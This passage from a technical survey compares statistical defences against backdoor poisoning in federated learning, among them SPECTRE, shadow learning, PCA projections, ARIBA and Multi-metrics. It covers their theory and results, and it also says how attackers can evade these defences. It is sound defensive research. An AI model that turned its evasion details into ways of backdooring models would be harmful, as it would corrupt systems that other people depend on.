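A neural network has no such ready-made features, but its representations, the vectors that a middle or late layer computes for each input, can be used instead. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) used them to remove poisoned images from a central training set. If the means of the clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart relative to their variance, the poison adds variance along the line between the means. The method finds the direction of greatest variance and removes the images whose representations lie furthest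 from the overall mean along it.

Searching for poison along the direction of greatest variance fails when clean images vary more in some other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that poison commonly separates from clean data in a low-variance direction, which this search misses. It therefore first whitens the data with a robust estimate of the clean covariance. Clean data then have the same variance in every direction, and the only extra variance comes from the poison, through the term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. This term causes masking in an ordinary covariance estimate, but after whitening it can be used to detect the poison.

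Wang and colleagues adapted the method to federated learning. Each client averages the representations of its examples that carry the attacker's target label and sends the average, hᵢ, to the server along with its update. The server then takes five steps:

1. It projects the averages onto the k directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis.
2. It estimates the honest mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ in those k coordinates with a robust algorithm.
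3. It whitens each projected average: h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂).
4. It gives each client a score that emphasises directions with excess variance.
5. It excludes clients above a threshold, set so that in the round used for fitting, about 1.5 times the assumed number of malicious clients exceed it.

The robust algorithm is a more recent method than the MCD. With enough Gaussian data, its covariance estimate provably has an error of order ε log(1/ε), whatever the number of dimensions.

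The score in the fourth step is the quantum entropy score:

tᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(β(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the average of h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ over all clients, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, exp is the matrix exponential and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The matrix Q has the same eigenvectors as Σ̃ and gives more weight to those with larger eigenvalues. With β = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared robust Mahalanobis distance divided by k. As β grows, the score approaches the squared deviation along the direction of greatest variance. Both teams used β = 4.

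The compromise helps because attacks differ in how many directions they affect. In one test by Hayase and colleagues with 500 poisoned images, 3 survived the filter with β = 0, 118 survived when only the top direction counted, and none survived with β = 4. In another test, with 62 poisoned images and three different triggers, 22 survived with β = 0, 5 when only the top direction counted, and 5 with β = 4.

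### Why ordinary whitening is not enough

Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the filter works only with a robust covariance. Honest vectors have mean zero and a large variance in every direction except u, along which they barely vary. All the poisoned vectors are at the same point along u.

As a numerical example, let d = 32 and ε = 15%, with an honest variance of 100 in every direction except u, where it is 0.01. The poisoned updates lie at a distance of 1 along u, which is ten honest standard deviations, so ρ = 10. The table gives the results for a large number of clients, assuming the robust estimate is exact.

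| | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of all vectors along u | 0.14 | 1 | 13.6 |
| Variance in each other direction | 85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Squared distance of a poisoned vector | 0.7 | 5.3 | 100 |
| Average squared distance of an honest vector | 3,100 | 36.7 | 32 |

Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is perpendicular to u. The poisoned vectors lie at the centre of the honest ones along that direction, so the filter removes only honest clients. If it removes 22.5% of all clients, the poisoned fraction rises from 15% to 19.4%.

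Ordinary whitening gives the pooled honest and poisoned data a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, so whichever direction appears to have the greatest variance in a given sample does so by chance. In 32 dimensions, that direction will probably be nearly perpendicular to u. The plain Mahalanobis distance does no better, because masking has reduced the poisoned score to 5.3, a seventh of the honest average.

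With robust whitening, the direction u stands out, and the quantum entropy score with β = 4 gives it 57 times the weight of any other direction. A poisoned vector then scores 65, compared with an honest average of 1. With β = 0, the same vector would score only 3.1, because the 31 uninformative directions would get as much weight as u.

Hayase and colleagues compared the same three options on CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many poisoned images the filter removed in five of their tests, all of which used the quantum entropy score.

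| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One altered pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, each in a third of the images | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two wave patterns, each in half of the images | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Corner patches on slightly distorted, correctly labelled images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

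The robust covariance removed nearly all the poison in every test. The ordinary covariance failed badly in three tests but removed all the poison in the last, so real data don't always behave like the constructed example.

The advantage may not carry over to every dataset either. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a backdoor hidden in small synthetic training sets. SPECTRE separated clean and poisoned samples well on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but its accuracy on the STL10 image set never exceeded 50%.

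### What the theory requires

Wang and colleagues' theorem requires the shift ρ to be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ bounds the scatter of the poison. In the proof, after robust whitening, the poison adds a variance of about ερ² along its own direction, while the error in the estimated covariance adds up to about ε log(1/ε) in any direction. Both are proportional to ε, so the poison stands out from the error only if ρ² is well above log(1/ε). The proof then shows that once the top direction points towards the poison, few poisoned clients pass the threshold.

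The theorem also needs a number of clients of order d²/ε³. Wang and colleagues projected the representations onto 32 dimensions. For d = 32 and ε = 0.15, the formula gives

32² / 0.15³ = 1,024 / 0.003375 ≈ 303,000

before constants and logarithmic factors. The experiments used 50 clients per round. The handwriting dataset, EMNIST, had only 3,383 users in total, and the CIFAR-10 experiments had 500. Even the MCD's rule of thumb of more than five updates per coordinate would call for over 160 clients per round.

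The server needs more clients when the poisoned fraction is smaller, because it has to detect a much fainter signal. At ε = 3%, which Wang and colleagues also tested, it needs about 38 million. The exponent of d would be hard to reduce. Hayase and colleagues report that a number of samples proportional to d is enough in principle, but only with algorithms whose running time grows exponentially. A theoretical lower bound suggests that fast algorithms need close to d² samples.

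The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can still work with 50 clients, but the theorem can't be used to explain why. The theorem also assumes Gaussian vectors, and Hayase and colleagues found that this assumption matters in practice. If k was too small, the projection could lose the direction that revealed the poison. If k was too large, the projection included directions in which clean data were irregular, and the robust estimate failed. In one test, 60 dimensions were already too many for 5,000 clean images. For each dataset, they tried many values of k and kept the one with the highest average score.

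### Filtering over many rounds

A filter that removes most of the poison in each round may still fail in the long run, because the model gradually learns the backdoor from the few poisoned updates that pass every round. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. They trained a model on EMNIST for 1,200 rounds with 15% malicious clients. The attack success rate was 0.99 with SPECTRE filtering in every round, and ended between 0.99 and 1 with Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and six other defences. With only 3% malicious clients, all of these defences eventually failed within 12,000 rounds.

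Shadow learning trains two models, a backbone and a shadow model. The backbone learns from all clients, including the malicious ones. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass the SPECTRE filter, and the server stops training it as soon as its accuracy on the target label levels off. If the data change, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch. The server uses the backbone's prediction unless that prediction is the attacker's target label, in which case it uses the shadow model's prediction.

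Early stopping works because a model learns a rare backdoor more slowly than the main task. With 3% malicious clients, a model trained without a filter reached 0.99 accuracy on the main task while the attack success rate was still at most 0.01, but with 25% it learned the backdoor first. The filter is meant to reduce the poisoned fraction enough for early stopping to work.

| Attack success rate | 15% malicious | 45% malicious |
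|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, SPECTRE filter alone | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| EMNIST, shadow learning | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, SPECTRE filter alone | 0.758 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, shadow learning | 0.014 | 0.187 |

Main-task accuracy on EMNIST stayed above 0.995. The results support the combination more than the robust covariance alone, which did not block the backdoor.

The server also needs to know which label the attacker is targeting, or else fit one filter per candidate label and keep those that separate clients most clearly. With 30% malicious clients, the second approach kept the average attack success rate near zero as long as the server could rule out at least one of the ten labels. The analysis also assumes that malicious clients choose their own data but otherwise follow the protocol. When Wang and colleagues let malicious clients adjust their training to make poisoned representations resemble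 clean ones, attack success on EMNIST stayed at about 7% or below.

An attacker can instead target the rounds when the server fits the filter. Wang and colleagues fit it once per shadow model and reuse it in later rounds. They simulated an attacker who controlled 30% of the clients on average and knew in which 30 of every 150 rounds the server looked for outliers. Concentrating malicious clients in those rounds distorted the filter. Attack success stayed below 5% while malicious clients made up less than 40% of the clients in those rounds, then rose until their share reached about 60%. It fell at higher shares because the attacker had too few clients left for the other rounds.

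Changing data can have a similar effect. In one test, honest clients gradually lost their examples of the target label while malicious clients kept theirs. When 64% of the examples with the target label were poisoned, attack success reached 75%. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced attack success to 34% and lowered main-task accuracy by about one percentage point. With most of the target-label examples poisoned, a robust estimate could not rely on an honest majority among them.

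The level at which clients average their representations also matters, especially when their data differ. Wang and colleagues compared three levels on EMNIST, giving each client one person's handwriting.

| What each client sends | Attack success, 15% malicious | Attack success, 45% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per example with the target label | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| One average over examples with the target label | 0.031 | 0.111 |
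| One average over all its examples | 0.572 | 0.736 |

An average over all of a client's examples depends mainly on which characters the client holds, and this variation hides the effect of a few poisoned images. When all clients had similar data and 15% were malicious, these averages held attack success to 0.022. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave clients increasingly different mixtures of digits. Attack success with the averages rose from 0.022 to 0.097 at a heterogeneity level of 0.4, and to 0.676 at the maximum of 1. Sending one vector per example avoids most of the problem but reveals more about each client's data.

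## Projecting updates onto fewer dimensions

To get a stable covariance estimate from a single round, a server needs to reduce the number of dimensions, as SPECTRE does with its projection. Using fewer coordinates would help even if the server knew the covariance of honest updates exactly, because every coordinate that the attack doesn't change adds noise to the score. But the reduction may also remove the coordinates that would have revealed the attack.

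### Noise from irrelevant coordinates

Honest updates' scores average d with a standard deviation of √(2d), so a fixed shift stands out less as d grows. The table extends the earlier comparison to one and ten coordinates. The server again uses the true Σ and excludes 1% of honest updates, and the shift is as large as update B's (ρ² = 28.8).

| Coordinates | Standard deviation of honest scores | Threshold | Share of poisoned updates caught | ρ that the server catches half the time |
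|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the direction of the shift) | 1.4 | 6.63 | 99.7% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 23.2 | 92% | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10,332 | 1.7% | 18.2 |

When the number of coordinates d is large, the largest shift an attacker can make without being flagged grows as the fourth root of d, so 10,000 times as many coordinates allow a shift ten times as large.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in image recognition in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used the Mahalanobis distance of its internal features to detect photographs from CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The unfamiliar images lay further out along the 120 directions of greatest variance. The two sets looked alike along the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total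 score. The detector ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one only 75% of the time.

Their remedy subtracts a second Mahalanobis distance, fitted to all the training data regardless of class. This cancels most of the uninformative terms, and it raised the figure to 81%. In a simulation where the two groups differed in a single coordinate, the figure rose from 83% to 100%. But the remedy needs data in labelled classes. If a server treats its honest clients as one group, the two distances are identical, so their difference is always zero.

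### Mahalanobis scoring after PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the k directions in which the updates vary most, which are the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. D² then becomes the sum of the k terms for those directions.

The n × n table of inner products, K, is enough to calculate this sum. Let uⱼ be the j-th eigenvector of K, scaled to length 1, and γⱼ its eigenvalue. The vector uⱼ has one entry uⱼᵢ for each client i. Client i's deviation along component j is √γⱼ · uⱼᵢ, and the sample variance along that component is γⱼ/(n − 1). Dividing the squared deviation by the variance cancels γⱼ, which leaves

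D² of client i = (n − 1)(u₁ᵢ² + … + u_kᵢ²)

The squared entries of each eigenvector add up to 1, so the average score for n clients and k components is (n − 1)k/n. With 50 clients, the average is 1.96 for two components and 4.9 for five. With 49 components, every client scores 48.0, which is the tie that Pires and Branco proved.

If the honest updates are Gaussian, the exact Beta threshold still applies with k in place of d, even when the updates have millions of parameters. This is because Gaussian data make all orientations of the eigenvectors of K equally likely, provided each eigenvector's entries add up to zero. The server must fix k before it looks at the round's updates. For 50 clients and k = 2, the 1% threshold is 8.5.

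There is no equally simple rule for choosing k, the number of components to keep. The rule of ten updates per coordinate would allow five components with 50 clients. A common alternative is to keep enough components to account for some share of the total variance, such as 95%. Defences that plot or cluster the updates often use two, which Tolpegin and colleagues chose to make the updates easier to visualise. All of these rules favour directions in which the updates vary a lot, but an attack may lie in other directions.

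### What PCA discards

In the two-parameter example, honest updates have a variance of 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). The first component accounts for 95% of the variance, so a server using the 95% rule would keep it and drop the other.

PCA has removed the direction that made the Mahalanobis distance useful here. Update B, (1.2, −1.2), lies entirely along that direction, so its score falls from 28.8 to 0, the lowest possible. Update A, (2, 2), keeps its full score of 4.21.

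Sending more copies of B doesn't restore the dropped direction, (1, −1), unless attackers outnumber honest clients. If a fraction ε of clients send B, the variance is (1 − ε)(0.1 + 2.88ε) along (1, −1) and (1 − ε) · 1.9 along (1, 1). The first is larger only when ε is above 62.5%.

### Attacks that become a leading component

A larger attack has the opposite effect. Suppose a tenth of the clients send (4, −4). The variance along (1, −1) rises to 2.97, compared with 1.71 along (1, 1), so the attack's direction becomes the first component. Each poisoned update then scores 8.7, above the one-dimensional threshold of 6.63.

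If a fifth of the clients send (4, −4), the same direction is still the first component, but each poisoned update scores only 3.9. This is masking again, because the score divides by variance that the attack created. Without that division, the poisoned updates are easy to separate, since they lie 5.66 from the honest mean along this component and the honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.32.

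A clustering algorithm that works on the unwhitened components can therefore succeed where a Mahalanobis threshold fails. *EnCAgg* (2026), for example, projects the updates onto two unwhitened components, clusters them by density, and uses a few trusted updates to identify the honest cluster. It argues that PCA amplifies the deviations of malicious updates, which is true of (4, −4) but not of B.

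In high dimensions, the attack also has to exceed chance variation before PCA can find its direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* calls this threshold the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Suppose that honest updates have a variance of 1 in every direction and that a fraction ε of the clients send identical updates shifted by ρ. Relative to the other directions, the variance along the shift is then 1 + ερ². By a formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the first component lines up with the shift, at least partly, only if

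ερ² > √(d/n)

Above this threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between them approaches (1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s), where s = ερ² and γ = d/n. Below it, the cosine tends to zero.

With 50 clients and 200 coordinates, ερ² must exceed 2 for PCA to detect the direction of the shift. If a tenth of the clients make a shift as large as B's, ερ² is 2.88 and the squared cosine between the first component and the shift is about 0.22, so even that component captures only about a fifth of the squared shift. If a twentieth of the clients do, ερ² is 1.44 and PCA misses the direction almost entirely. The threshold and the squared cosine are large-sample approximations. Real honest updates also vary strongly in some directions, and the attack has to exceed that variation to appear in the first few components.

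### Which components carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested high- and low-variance components separately. They used the 512 features that a network trained on CIFAR-10 computes just before its output to try to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The table shows how often each score ranked an anomalous image above an ordinary one.

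| Score | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 components | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, components 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, components 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Euclidean distance | 89.33% |

The first nine components explained about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512. The other 503 reached only 20.5% accuracy, but anomaly detection depended entirely on them. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) puts this into practice with "negated PCA", which keeps the components with the smallest variance to find subtle defects in images.

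Ren and colleagues found the reverse, with the signal in the top 120 directions, though their anomalies resembled the training data much more closely. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared many pretrained vision models by adding components from either end of the spectrum. Some models needed only a few high-variance components, others needed most of the spectrum, and one did best with mainly low-variance components. A server operator who has never seen the attack can't know which case applies.

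Nor can it simply copy Kamoi and Kobayashi's choice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 98 for each of the 512 features, so even the small variances were well estimated. In a round with more parameters than clients, the scores over all n − 1 components add up to the same total for everyone. A client's score on the low-variance components is therefore this total minus its score on the high-variance ones:

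score on components k + 1 to n − 1 = (n − 1)²/n − score on components 1 to k

Using the remaining components instead of the top ones exactly reverses the ranking of the clients. Both choices are defensible, but they would lead the server to exclude opposite clients, and the round's own data can't settle which is right. To use low-variance directions, the server needs a covariance estimate from other updates. The FedRR detector of Xie and colleagues did this by taking the main directions from 50 clean rounds and measuring the part of each update that lay outside them.

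### Keeping only the last layer

A server can also use its knowledge of the network to choose coordinates. In a classifier, the last layer is a natural choice, as Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) explain in *FL-Defender*. It has one output neuron per class, and each neuron's error on an example is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of its class and y is 1 if the example has that label and 0 otherwise. On a picture of a dog, an honest client's error is negative for the dog neuron and positive for the cat neuron, while a client that has relabelled dogs as cats gets the opposite signs.

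These errors are direct factors in the last layer's gradients. In earlier layers, their effect mixes with that of many parameters unrelated to the attack. Backdoors are harder to find because the attacker also trains on clean examples of the same class, which push the same neurons' weights in the direction that honest clients' updates do.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer compared 20 updates from a ResNet-18 network, four of them poisoned. When the clients had similar data, reducing the last-layer gradients to two principal components separated the poisoned updates from the rest. Reducing the whole update to two components did not, and neither did using the raw last-layer gradients. With non-IID clients, that method failed for label flipping, and only PCA on a table of cosine similarities between clients worked well. Backdoors remained difficult to detect with non-IID clients, whichever features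 were used.

The last layer still needs further reduction. In a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes, it has 5,130 parameters, far more than the 20 clients, so full whitening would again give every client the same score. FL-Defender weights clients without whitening, using the cosine similarity of their two components to a median, accumulated over rounds. With four malicious clients relabelling dogs as cats, it cut the attack success rate from 33.6% to 15.0% on IID data and from 29.6% to 16.6% on non-IID data. With plain averaging and no attack, the model still misclassified about 15% of dogs as cats.

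An earlier defence by Tolpegin and colleagues used even fewer parameters, only those connected to the output neuron of the class under suspicion. If that class is unknown, the server has to repeat the analysis for every class. Tolpegin and colleagues collected these parameters over 190 rounds with five clients each, which gave about 950 vectors instead of the five from a single round. They scaled each parameter to mean 0 and variance 1, which is the diagonal form of whitening, then applied PCA and plotted two components.

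In the plots, poisoned and honest updates formed visibly different clusters on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The experiments used 50 clients with similar data, of which between 2% and 20% were malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues gave no error rates and no rule for drawing a boundary between the clusters, so the result shows that the updates contain information that could help a server detect poisoning, but not how reliably the server could use it.

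### More uniform clusters

*STAR-FL* replaces visual inspection of a plot with an automatic decision. It applies PCA to the last-layer updates, keeps two components, and splits the clients into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. It treats the cluster with the higher average cosine similarity between members as malicious, because its plots showed that poisoned updates were more uniform than honest ones. Obioma and colleagues found that backdoored clients' representations have low variance across several leading components, not only the first.

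STAR-FL clusters updates without whitening them, and whitening would probably make it less effective. If 30% of the clients in a large round are poisoned and send identical updates, masking limits their squared Mahalanobis distance to 2.3. With two components, the average squared distance across all clients is 2, so the poisoned clients would barely stand out.

The experiments used 20 clients, half of which took part in each round, and the attackers poisoned every third round. With 30% malicious clients, the full defence cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 78.1% to 72.6%. The defence worked about as well when attackers added random noise to their updates, used several triggers and attacked in every round.

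The full defence also compares each client's update with its past ones and reverses the model's change in parameters where clients disagree about the sign. In a test with 10% malicious clients, the clustering step alone held attack success to 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. The sign rule alone did about as well, at 1.3% and 4.7%. This is weak evidence for the uniformity argument, which depends on attackers resembling each other. Two of the 20 clients were malicious, and random selection brings both into the same round only about a quarter of the time.

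Uneven data weakened the defence. With 30% malicious clients and the most uneven data tested, attack success rose to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10.

A malicious client that writes its own update could evade a defence that examines only the last layer by leaving that layer unchanged and placing the backdoor in earlier ones. *FedSurrogate* (2026) instead reselects the layers to examine each round, based on how much the clients' updates differ in direction, and clusters the clients on those layers.

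### Random projection

A random projection multiplies every update by a matrix of random numbers with k rows. It requires no assumptions about the attack, and the server can draw a new matrix each round so that attackers can't prepare for it. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use it to speed up defences based on Euclidean distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the projection changes the squared length of every combination of the n updates by at most a fraction τ, provided that

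k ≥ (18/τ²)(n + 2 ln(2/δ))

For 50 clients, τ = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this requires about 4,360 dimensions. Zuo and colleagues used 4,096. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients sending random noise, the projection cut Krum's running time from 7.9 seconds to 0.07, while the best accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 67.2%. Most other results were similarly close, but some losses were larger. For example, the accuracy of Bulyan, another distance-based defence, fell from 51.1% to 43.8% on CIFAR-100 with very uneven data and 30% of clients attacking.

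The guarantee covers Euclidean distances, not whitened ones. If the server projected updates from 50 clients onto 4,096 coordinates, every client would have the same Mahalanobis distance. To tell the clients apart, the server would have to project onto far fewer than 50 dimensions, where the guarantee no longer holds.

A small random projection also loses most of the attack. Suppose honest updates have a variance of 1 in each of 10,000 directions and the server keeps ten of those directions at random. The standard deviation of honest scores drops from 141 to 4.5, a factor of about 32, but the squared shift drops by a factor of 1,000 on average, which takes B's from 28.8 to 0.03. Reducing dimensions makes detection easier only if it preserves more of the attack's shift than a random projection would.

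Statisticians whiten data after random projection to test whether two groups have the same mean. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) projects both groups onto k dimensions and applies Hotelling's T² test, which measures the Mahalanobis distance between the group means. *RAPTT* (2014) proves that a test of this kind keeps its intended false-alarm rate when k is smaller than the number of observations. These tests benefit from averaging over each group, which reduces the noise in its mean, whereas a server scoring clients one at a time doesn't have this advantage.

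### Autoencoders trained on public data

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers, then tries to reconstruct the input from them. If it is trained on honest updates, it should reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. With only linear layers and a squared error, the best autoencoder projects onto the same directions as PCA, and its error is the squared length of the part of the update that PCA discards. In the two-parameter example with one component, update A has an error of 0, honest updates average 0.1, and update B has an error of 2.88.

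This restores the direction that PCA scoring loses, but without whitening. Like FedRR, it misses attacks along the retained directions because they produce no error.

In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used an autoencoder, which projects updates nonlinearly, to detect malicious clients. The server first trains the federated model centrally on public data and records the parameters after each step. It then trains the autoencoder on a random sample of the coordinates to keep the input small. In each federated round, the server excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above that round's average.

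The experiments used rounds of 100 clients, 20 to 50 of them malicious, with non-IID data. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged clients that were malicious with the share of malicious clients that the detector flagged.

| Dataset | Added noise | Reversed signs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| MNIST (digits) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
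| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The backdoor results are more informative than those for reversed signs and heavy noise, which change an update drastically and are therefore easier to detect. But even the backdoor results benefited from unusually good reference data, because the "public" data were the test portions of the same three datasets. Real public data may match the clients' data less closely. Random sampling of coordinates could also miss a backdoor confined to a few parameters.

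Because the threshold is the average error, the server excludes at least one client every round unless all errors are equal, even when every client is honest. Li and colleagues reported a negligible loss of accuracy in a test with only honest clients, but the server could repeatedly exclude a client with unusual data.

Later detectors do not need public data. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) trains the autoencoder on client models that an earlier check has judged reliable, and also flags errors above the average. *FedNIA* (2025) trains it on the global model's activations and sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the clients' errors. Poisoned updates that get past the filter can influence the model that supplies the next round's training data, so FedNIA relies on an honest majority to limit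 their effect.

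## Scoring pieces or summaries of updates

PCA and random projection shorten the updates but still leave the server with one vector per client. ARIBA and Multi-metrics instead score pieces or summaries of the updates. ARIBA cuts one layer of each update into small pieces, which gives the server thousands of short vectors. Multi-metrics reduces each update to three numbers, so there are more clients than coordinates even with only ten clients. In both cases, the server can invert the sample covariance without ridge or shrinkage, but it can no longer tell some poisoned updates from honest ones.

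### Pooling the kernels of one layer

Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, known as kernels, over their input. The part of an update that belongs to such a layer is therefore a collection of small grids, all the same size. Mi, Guan and Zhou (2022), in *ARIBA*, treat each grid as a data point. The server chooses one convolutional layer, by default the first, and takes five steps:

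1. It subtracts the clients' average from each client's update.
2. It cuts the result into kernels and pools the kernels of all clients.
3. It calculates one covariance matrix from the pool, then the Mahalanobis distance of every kernel.
4. It marks a fixed share of the kernels, those with the largest distances, as anomalous.
5. It counts each client's marked kernels and excludes the clients with the highest and lowest counts.

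A high count is the obvious sign of poisoning, but the server also excludes updates with low counts because some attackers train on the backdoor and the main task in parallel. Mi and colleagues observed that the two objectives can then pull the weights in opposite directions and partly cancel, leaving the malicious kernels less scattered than honest ones.

A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights, so the covariance matrix has only 45 distinct entries. If the layer has 64 filters and the images have three colour channels, each client supplies 64 × 3 = 192 kernels, and 50 clients supply 9,600, or more than 1,000 per coordinate. If the kernels were independent and Gaussian, the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix would be too large by only 0.1% on average. If the server used the whole layer instead of cutting it into kernels, it would have 50 vectors with 1,728 coordinates each, and every client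 would get the same score.

The server could also compare the clients' kernels at each position separately instead of pooling them. With 50 clients this would be feasible, though the inverse covariance matrix would be about 26% too large on average. With ten clients it would fail, because a kernel has nine coordinates, one fewer than the number of clients, and by Pires and Branco's result every client would then score 8.1 at every position. Pooling breaks this tie by assuming that honest kernels vary in the same way at all positions. In effect, ARIBA uses a block-diagonal covariance matrix with the same nine-by-nine block for every kernel.

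Counting each client's marked kernels combines weak evidence from many kernels. Suppose 50 clients, five of them malicious, each submit 192 kernels, and the server marks 10% of the 9,600 total. If it marks 30% of the malicious clients' kernels, each of these clients has 57.6 marks on average. The remaining 672 marks fall on the 45 honest clients, an average of 14.9 each. If the marks were independent, the honest counts would have a standard deviation of 3.7, so the two averages would differ by more than 11 standard deviations, even though 70% of the malicious clients' kernels are unmarked.

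### How ARIBA performed

Mi and colleagues tested three backdoors. The first relabelled a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker, as Bhagoji and colleagues had done. The second used a group of bright pixels on handwritten fives as its trigger, and the third used the green paint on some cars. They tested the first two on a small network with two convolutional layers and the third on a ResNet-18.

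In the main tests, ten clients took part in each round. One was malicious and multiplied its update by ten. ARIBA identified that client in all three attacks and blocked every backdoor without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A simple check on the length of the updates also blocked all three backdoors, so these results do not show that the server needs kernel scores. ARIBA's value depends on whether it can stop attackers who avoid that check.

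Mi and colleagues measured how clearly the malicious client stood out with a quantity they call defence confidence. If m is the number of kernels per client, it is

C = log(ratio) / log(m)

where the ratio is the malicious client's count divided by the highest honest count, or the lowest honest count divided by the malicious client's, whichever is larger. C is positive only if the malicious client has the most extreme count. It reaches 1 if, for example, the server marks all m of the malicious client's kernels and no more than one from any honest client. Against the three unmodified attacks, C was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0.

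In a harder test, the attacker added a penalty to its training objective for moving away from the global model's update, which defeated the length check. ARIBA still identified the attacker, with C at 0.35 or above. For a client with 64 kernels, that means a count at least 4.3 times any honest client's, or at most 1/4.3 of it.

In another test, the attack was split among several malicious clients so that each could multiply its update by a smaller factor, and C stayed positive. However, Mi and colleagues put factors below 2 outside the scope of the defence because, with ten clients, an attacker would then need to control a majority to replace the global model in one round. An attacker doesn't have to replace it in one round, since Wang and colleagues' experiments on backdoor leakage showed that a model can learn a backdoor gradually. Mi and colleagues themselves set the factor to 1 to get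 past Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

The choice of layer mattered little in their tests. C stayed above 0.5 for every convolutional layer under the sandal attack, and also when each client held only some of the classes. Scoring a random sample of the kernels worked almost as well as scoring all of them. The Mahalanobis distance was also the fastest of six anomaly detectors. It took 0.51 seconds for 4,000 kernels, while the others took from 2.6 seconds to more than five minutes.

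### Where the pooling assumptions fail

A client's kernels are not independent, because they all come from the same training run on the same data. An honest client with unusual images may shift many kernels at once. If the marks within a client have a correlation of 0.1 in the example with 192 kernels per client, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + 191 × 0.1 = 20.1, and the standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 16.6. The gap between malicious and honest clients then shrinks from more than 11 standard deviations to 2.6. The server still has only 50 clients from which to judge how much honest clients differ from each other, even though it has 9,600 kernels.

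The shared covariance matrix causes a different error. Because the clients' deviations sum to zero at each position after the first step, the pooled matrix is the average of the covariance matrices at all positions. Suppose honest weights are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 at half of the positions (the noisy ones) and 0.01 at the other half (the quiet ones). The pooled variance is then 0.505. If a malicious client shifts one weight at a quiet position by 0.5, that is five honest standard deviations. The shift would add 25 to D² under that position's own covariance, but it adds only 0.5 under the pooled covariance. Honest kernels at the noisy positions average 17.8, so they receive nearly all the marks. The Neurotoxin attack targets such quiet parameters.

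Pooling does not change the poisoned fraction, so masking is still possible, but it does less harm here than it would with a fixed threshold. If the malicious deviations point in many directions, they inflate all the variances by similar factors. Every distance then shrinks by about the same proportion, so the ranking the server uses to choose which kernels to mark hardly changes.

The last step always excludes some honest clients. With ten clients and one attacker, removing the clients with the highest and lowest counts excludes at least one honest client, and at least two in a round without an attack. This does little harm when honest clients are interchangeable, but more if the same unusual clients have the extreme counts round after round.

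### Three numbers per client

Multi-metrics, which Huang introduced in the paper on Euclidean distance cited earlier, keeps the whole model in view but describes each client very briefly. Let w be the global model that the server sent out and uᵢ the update from client i. The server calculates three features:

- the Manhattan length aᵢ, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of uᵢ
- the Euclidean length bᵢ
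- the cosine similarity cᵢ between w and the client's finished model, w + uᵢ

It then measures how far each client lies from the others on each feature, by adding up the absolute differences:

tᵢ = (Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ|, Σⱼ |bᵢ − bⱼ|, Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ|)

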